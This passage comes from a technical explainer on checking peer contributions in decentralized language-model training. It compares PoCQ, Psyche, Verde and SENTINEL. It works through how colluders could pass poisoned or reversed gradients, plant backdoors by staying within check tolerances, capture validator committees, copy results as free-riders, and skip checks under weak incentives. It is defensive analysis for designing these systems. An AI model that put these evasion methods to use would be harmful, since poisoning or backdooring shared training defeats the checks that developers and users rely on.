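Recomputation also catches false updates that look normal. With four attackers and uneven data, PoCQ rejected more than 90% of updates that contained strong noise or reversed signs, but none from "A Little Is Enough", the attack that BTARD's clipping was least effective against. Abed and colleagues argue that four such attackers among 20 peers do less harm than rejecting honest updates would, but acknowledge that the difference shrinks as attackers become more common.

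PoCQ has the same weakness against copying. It removed all four free-riders that submitted exact copies of other peers' updates, because the same commitments were already on the blockchain. When four free-riders altered their copies slightly, it caught none of them. Accuracy barely changed, at 77.2%, because the copies were almost identical to honest updates. But the free-riders had contributed nothing, and only a check that each peer had done the work behind its update could have caught them. Recomputing the updates would check this, but PoCQ's hospitals would have to share their patients' data.

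### Drawing after the commitments close

The simplest fix is to choose the validators after all peers have committed to their updates. A hash of all the commitments wouldn't be a safe seed for this choice, because the last peer to commit could try different commitments until the hash selected favorable validators. VeriLLM's simpler draw has the same weakness.

A draw like BTARD's would avoid this. Peers would commit to their random strings along with their updates, then reveal the strings but keep the updates hidden until the validators had been drawn. This would add one short signed message per peer to each round, and the leader would no longer have any special control over the assignment. PoCQ would also need a penalty for peers that withhold their strings. Hospitals probably have steadier connections than home volunteers, so a strict penalty would be less likely to remove honest peers.

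*DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) already follows this order in a system for adapting large models to private data. A program on a blockchain creates the checking tasks only after peers have submitted their updates. Validators then commit to their results before revealing them, so they can't copy one another's results.

With the new order, colluders could still capture a committee by luck, but they could no longer wait until they had one before committing a poisoned update. In the group of four, a poisoner that reversed its update would fail about 96 times for each success, assuming that honest validators always spot the reversal. In the group of eight, it would fail only about three times for each success, so the new order would help much less.

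PoCQ could make false approvals riskier by also opening the direction test for a random sample of accepted updates. If it opened one in ten and expelled validators whose votes were false, a captured committee of five would have a 10% chance of losing at least three colluders each time it approved a reversed update. However, each opening would show a hospital's update to more of its peers, which could compromise patients' privacy.

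## Psyche, Verde and SENTINEL: who checks in open training networks

Networks that train large language models over the internet have mostly avoided drawing checkers from all their peers. Psyche plans to have peers recompute one another's work but hasn't decided how. Verde can settle a dispute between two machines but doesn't choose the machines. SENTINEL assigns the checking to machines the network's operator controls.

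### Psyche: witnesses confirm delivery

Psyche is a training network from Nous Research, which builds open-source language models. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a coordinator, a program on the Solana blockchain that keeps the list of peers and moves them all from one phase of training to the next. The coordinator also supplies the random numbers that decide which data each peer trains on and which peers act as witnesses.

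1. The coordinator publishes a random seed, which tells the peers which data to use.
2. Each peer computes its update, compresses it and shares it with the others.
3. The witnesses record which results have been shared and send the coordinator a summary.
4. If enough witnesses report, the next step begins. If not, training pauses and some of the peers save the model.

The summary is a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. For each result, several hash functions pick one bit each, and the witness sets those bits to 1. Anyone can then check whether a result is in the summary by looking up its bits. If they are all 1, it probably is, and if any is 0, it isn't. With 100 results, 1,000 bits and seven hash functions, a result that isn't in the summary would still have all its bits set to 1 about 0.8% of the time.

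The witnesses' list of shared results can show only that the results arrived, although Nous Research describes witnessing as a check of both liveness and correctness. A poisoner who delivers a false gradient on time therefore passes the check. Recomputing the results is a separate job, which Nous Research calls verifying.

Colluders can exploit even the check on delivery. Peers that don't receive a result complain to the coordinator, which removes the sender after enough complaints. If there are enough colluders to reach that threshold by themselves, they can remove honest peers with false complaints. In BTARD, peers settle an accusation about a gradient by recomputing it, but recomputation can't show whether a message arrived.

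Nous Research doesn't explain how the coordinator makes its seed. The seed determines the peers' data, so they need it before they start training, which is too early to choose checkers. Psyche would need a second random number, drawn after the peers commit to their results. If that number came from the blockchain, the block producer might be able to bias it, as on Ethereum.

The rest of the design would suit drawing the checker later. Peers already announce a hash of each result so that others can download it, and the hash could serve as the commitment. They also train on one step while exchanging results from the step before, so a result from step 0 doesn't enter the model until step 2. A checker drawn as soon as the hashes were out might finish in time to keep a false gradient out of the model, whereas BTARD can only ban the peer afterwards.

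Nous Research has a theoretical model for verification but says a practical version is "still an open problem". LambdaClass, which is helping to build Psyche, adds only that selected nodes "should recompute" another node's training (*Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*). Nous Research's later update, *The Next Phase of Psyche*, announces new models and more flexible training software but no change to verification.

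In the meantime, Psyche has relied on vetting. Lidin and colleagues list its 40-billion-parameter Consilience run among those open only to approved participants, which excludes most of the strangers Nous Research designed the network for.

### Poison within the tolerance

Psyche's checkers would have to accept results that don't match exactly, because graphics cards round differently and Psyche's compression makes the differences larger. Each peer sends only the positions and signs of the strongest components of its update. Peers' copies of the model also differ slightly, so two honest peers with the same data may choose different positions.

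Suppose two honest peers each send 100 positions and usually have 90 in common. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared positions by the number that appear in either list, is 90/110, or 0.82. A rule that accepts any index above 0.8 would also accept a peer that sends 90 correct positions and 10 of its own choice.

Nous Research therefore plans to combine the index with two other measures. Hamming distance counts the positions where two results differ, and Manhattan distance adds the sizes of the differences. Nous Research warns that an attacker could make the differences cancel out in the Manhattan measure. This can't happen in the standard version, which adds absolute values, but an attacker could still concentrate the whole permitted difference on a few parameters.

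Colluders can exploit a check's tolerance more than a single poisoner can. Suppose 64 peers submit values for one parameter, and the check accepts anything within a distance d of the correct value. Even if 48 honest peers are all off by d in random directions, their errors mostly cancel and shift the average by only about 0.11d. If the other 16 peers collude and all push by d in the same direction, they shift it by 0.25d.

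Over 10,000 steps, the honest errors mostly cancel and add up to about 11d, while the colluders' pushes add up to 2,500d, even though every gradient passes the check. Honest gradients would counteract the shift if it raised the model's error, but they would do much less to counteract a backdoor that left the error unchanged.

Nous Research acknowledges that a lax tolerance would allow "subtle and consistent influence" and says that only experiments can show how much. The best evidence so far comes from Su and colleagues' tests of OVIG, in which attackers who stayed within the tolerance never achieved their goal. Each of three earlier methods failed against the same kind of attack in at least one setting. One of them, Proof-of-Learning, measures the overall distance between two sets of model weights. Su and colleagues argue that a single figure can hide a large change to a few parameters,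 so OVIG compares the whole distribution of differences.

Psyche's three measures are also overall figures, so they may have the same weakness. OVIG's result may also not carry over to Psyche. OVIG's tolerance could be narrow because its checkers start from the provider's saved model and compare gradients directly, while Psyche's would also have to cover the differences between peers' models and the effects of compression.

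### Verde: narrowing a dispute to one operation

Gensyn, a company that builds tools for distributed machine learning, took the opposite approach and tried to remove the numerical differences. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which a client gives the same training job to two or more machines, called trainers. The client accepts the results if they match; otherwise, a referee with little computing power works out which trainers are wrong.

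The protocol relies on the fact that two trainers who start from the same model and end with different ones must have diverged at some particular operation. Suppose they disagree about a run of 8,000 steps:

1. During training, both trainers save the model and its hash every 400 steps. The referee compares the hashes and finds that they match at step 2,800 but not at step 3,200.
2. The trainers repeat those 400 steps and record a hash every 20. The hashes match at step 2,960 but not at step 2,980.
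3. They repeat those 20 steps and record a hash after each one. The first mismatch is at step 2,972.
4. For that step, each trainer lists every operation in an agreed order, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
5. The referee settles that one operation.

The trainers repeat 420 steps, about 5% of the run. Saving the model more often would reduce the number of repeated steps but take more storage. For a model with eight billion parameters, 20 saved copies take up a few hundred gigabytes and 100 take up a few terabytes.

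If the trainers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks at the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee asks for proof that the value comes from the saved model or an earlier operation that both accept. The referee does a calculation only if they disagree about the output. For example, if both say the operation is 3 × 4, but one gets 12 and the other 13, the referee does the multiplication. Real operations involve large tables of numbers, but the referee still needs only about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

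A cryptographic proof is the usual way to show that work was done correctly without repeating it, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work itself. Proving one training step of a model with 125 million parameters takes about 15 minutes.

### Why every bit has to match

Verde compares exact hashes, as BTARD does, so two honest trainers whose graphics cards round differently could end up in a dispute. The referee would then reject whichever result didn't match its own.

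Arun and colleagues therefore built RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on every card. Each number in a matrix product, for example, is a sum of many terms. RepOps calculates different numbers in parallel but adds the terms of each in a fixed order.

Exact matching leaves colluders no margin of error to exploit, but the fixed order of operations slows training. Training a one-billion-parameter model took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre card, and 374% longer on the older T4. The published version also works only with 32-bit numbers and one graphics card per trainer. Su and colleagues calculate that OVIG, which accepts small differences, adds about a fifth as much computation as an earlier exact-replay method.

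Exact matching also depends on everyone running the same software. According to Gensyn's developer documentation, the latest release of its tools may fail to reproduce some results from earlier versions. Peers in a training run would have to upgrade together or risk falsely accusing one another.

Gensyn now offers these tools for running trained models on systems with one or more graphics cards. It has archived the training products from its test network and currently runs no official training swarms.

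### When every trainer is dishonest

Verde needs only one honest trainer, however many are dishonest. But if all the trainers collude and send the same false result, the referee isn't called because there is no disagreement. If they send different false results, the referee eliminates all but one and accepts the one that remains.

Verde's safety therefore depends on who chooses the trainers, which it leaves to the client or the surrounding network. If 30% of peers collude and the network picks two trainers at random, both will be colluders about 9% of the time. Each extra trainer lowers that risk but has to repeat the whole job, whereas BTARD uses far less computation because its validators recheck only a sample of the work. Colluders who find out that they fill every trainer slot for a job can also cheat without risk, as in SETI@home.

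Arun and colleagues recognise the need for trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share the same faults, as they might if they all rented from one data centre. A client who knows several independent companies may do better by choosing among them than by drawing from anonymous peers, since it is hard to tell which peers in an open network are independent.

The referee can also be a weak point. According to *Verde*, Gensyn's summary of the protocol, the referee could be a program on a blockchain or a jury of verifiers. Colluders might take over a jury, as they might any committee. They can't outvote a program, but Ethereum's programs don't natively support the fractional numbers that neural networks use, a problem Arun and colleagues leave to future work.

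### Checkers who skip the work

Verde can fail even when trainers don't collude. If the first trainer sends its hash openly, the second can copy it without doing any work, and nobody will dispute the hash if it is wrong. The network could prevent this by having both trainers publish commitments first, with each trainer's identifier mixed in, as in BTARD's draw, but colluders could still share the answer privately.

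The temptation is stronger when a checker speaks up only if it finds an error, because silence then looks the same as an honest pass. Suppose recomputing a gradient costs c, exposing a false one earns a bounty B, and a share r of gradients are false. Doing the work pays only if

rB > c.

If one gradient in 1,000 is false, the bounty must be more than 1,000 times the cost of a check for checking to be profitable. The required bounty rises as the checks deter more cheating, and no bounty is large enough if nobody cheats.

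Heavier penalties don't necessarily reduce cheating. Suppose a cheat gains g from an unchecked false gradient and loses L if caught, while a checker spends c on each check and gains B by catching a cheat. If everyone acts in their own interest, checkers check just often enough to make cheating unattractive, a share g/(g + L) of the time. Cheats cheat just often enough to make checking worthwhile, a share c/B of the time. Raising L therefore reduces checking and leaves the rate of cheating unchanged.

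With c = 1, B = 100, g = 10 and L = 190, checkers recompute 5% of gradients and 1% of gradients are false. If the penalty L rises to 990, checkers recompute only 1%, and the share of false gradients stays the same. To reduce that share, the network has to lower the cost of checking or raise the bounty. But the bounty can't exceed the penalty, or two colluders could make money by having one cheat and the other report it.

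The network could instead plant false gradients, so that checkers always have something to find. If the bounty covers the cost of 100 checks, planting them in slightly more than 1% of checks would be enough to make checking worthwhile. SEDULity's hidden training seeds serve a similar purpose. The network would have to keep the planted gradients out of the average and prevent checkers from recognising them, just as Bayanihan must prevent saboteurs from recognising test jobs.

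None of these measures stops a checker from letting an accomplice's bad gradient through, because the checker can collect the bounties for planted errors without reporting the real one. Arun and colleagues leave the design of incentives open and suggest BoLD, a system for settling disputes on blockchains, as a possible model.

### SENTINEL: trusted machines between the layers

SENTINEL avoids lazy and colluding checkers by having the operator run the checking machines itself. Each worker holds one stage of the model's layers. It passes those layers' outputs, called activations, to the next stage and passes gradients back to the previous one, so one false message can spoil the work of honest machines further along.

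In SENTINEL, a trusted verifier between each pair of pipeline stages receives every message and checks it without recomputing anything. The verifier keeps a running average of past messages and flags a worker whose message is too far from that average on any of four measures, such as the share of numbers with the opposite sign. It bans a worker immediately for an extreme deviation, or after five smaller ones, though 100 steps in a row without a deviation cancel one of the smaller ones.

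*SENTINEL* rejects random sampling because some attacks can damage training within a few steps. Its verifiers instead examine every message, so there is no random selection for an attacker to predict or influence.

In the main experiments, 128 workers trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, in 16 stages of eight workers. Two of the eight workers at most stages were malicious. Without an attack, the model's final error was 3.82. (This is a measure of how badly it predicts text, so lower is better.)

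| Attack | Attackers caught | Average steps to a ban | Final error with checks | Final error without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations set to zero | 100% | 6.5 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Subtle noise in activations | 100% | 6.5 | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.3 | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 79% | 211 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Reversed gradients | 0% | – | 3.89 | 3.89 |

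The verifiers caught the most damaging attacks quickly. They missed reversed gradients completely, but these had little effect on the model's overall error. This supports *SENTINEL*'s main argument that attacks too small to detect are also too small to disrupt training. It offers little evidence about backdoors, which *SENTINEL* treats as a separate problem.

When three of the eight workers at a stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, the verifiers caught 92% of the attackers on one dataset, but 16% of the workers they banned were honest. In a run with 176 workers and a four-billion-parameter model, they caught only 69% of attackers.

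### The collusion test

SENTINEL can cope with up to 60% of the malicious workers attacking at the same time. In the experiment behind this figure, 37.5% of workers were again malicious, so the limit is about 22% of all workers. The malicious workers added subtle noise to their activations, and the researchers varied how many attacked at once. Above the limit, the verifiers flagged many more honest workers.

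This collusion is fairly mild, because the attackers coordinated only their timing and had no accomplices among the verifiers. In a separate test, attackers who knew the detection method copied its running average and tried to drift slowly away from it, but the verifiers caught all of them.

SENTINEL also assumes that honest workers make up a majority at every stage. The experiments ensured this by placing a fixed number of attackers at each stage, but an open network would have to place workers at random. If 32 of 128 workers collude and the network assigns them at random to 16 stages of eight, each stage has about an 11% chance of getting at least four colluders and so lacking an honest majority. The chance that this happens in at least one stage is about 84%.

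*SENTINEL* gives a formula for how many attackers random placement can tolerate. For 16 stages of eight workers, the formula can't guarantee with 99% confidence that every stage has an honest majority, even against a single attacker. With 64 workers per stage, it allows about 266 attackers among 1,024 workers, or 26%. If attackers could choose their own stage, four false identities could deny a stage of eight its honest majority.

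### Losing the trusted position

Pluralis Research developed both SENTINEL and Agora. SENTINEL's verifiers were to run on trainers, the machines that passed messages between stages. This made checking cheap. *SENTINEL* estimates that a trainer costs about 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker with a graphics card.

Agora has since moved away from this design. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* reports that a run in September 2026 tested direct routing between peers instead of central trainers. Each worker now picks a machine at the next stage and sends its activations there directly, according to Pluralis's *Training Architecture*. Pluralis still runs a central directory, but no training data passes through it, so the directory can't check the messages. The description of the new design doesn't mention verifiers.

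Direct routing removes the central point that all traffic had to pass through, which was also the obvious place for SENTINEL's checks. Workers could check the messages they receive, but colluders would then do some of the checking. *SENTINEL* notes that volunteers acting as trainers would need proper authentication and leaves this to future work. The problem is likely to matter, because Pluralis Research's *Overview* expects that a long run will eventually attract peers who join to disrupt it.

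Covenant-72B also kept checking in one place, by leaving the scoring of contributions to a designated validator.

### What a trusted checker is worth

Gensyn argues that a trusted intermediary can't repeat every task in a large network. It could still repeat a sample. In BTARD's run with 64 peers, 31 of them colluding, each draw assigned four validators, of which an average of only 2.1 were honest. Two trusted machines would so catch almost as many poisoners as four drawn validators. At SENTINEL's price for a worker, the two machines would cost about $2.40 an hour.

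Trusted machines have a larger advantage over validators drawn from the peers when false identities are easy to create. If one attacker controls 991 of 1,000 peers, fewer than 1% of drawn validators are honest, while a trusted machine works as well as before. The operator would still have to choose at random which peers to check, and do so after they had committed to their gradients.

The drawback is that everyone has to trust the operator. Anyone who steals the operator's keys, or an operator who wants a backdoor in the model, can approve any gradient, and the other peers can't check it themselves. When validators are drawn at random from the peers, an attacker has to control a large share of the peers to do the same.

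Trusted checks are most practical when a network isn't yet very open. At one point during the eight-billion-parameter Agora run, a dashboard from Pluralis Research showed that the company operated 92% of the computing power and contributors 8%. Pluralis could have repeated all of the contributors' work with less than a tenth of its own computing power. If contributors had supplied 92% and Pluralis 8%, repeating all of the contributors' work would have taken more than 11 times the computing power Pluralis had.
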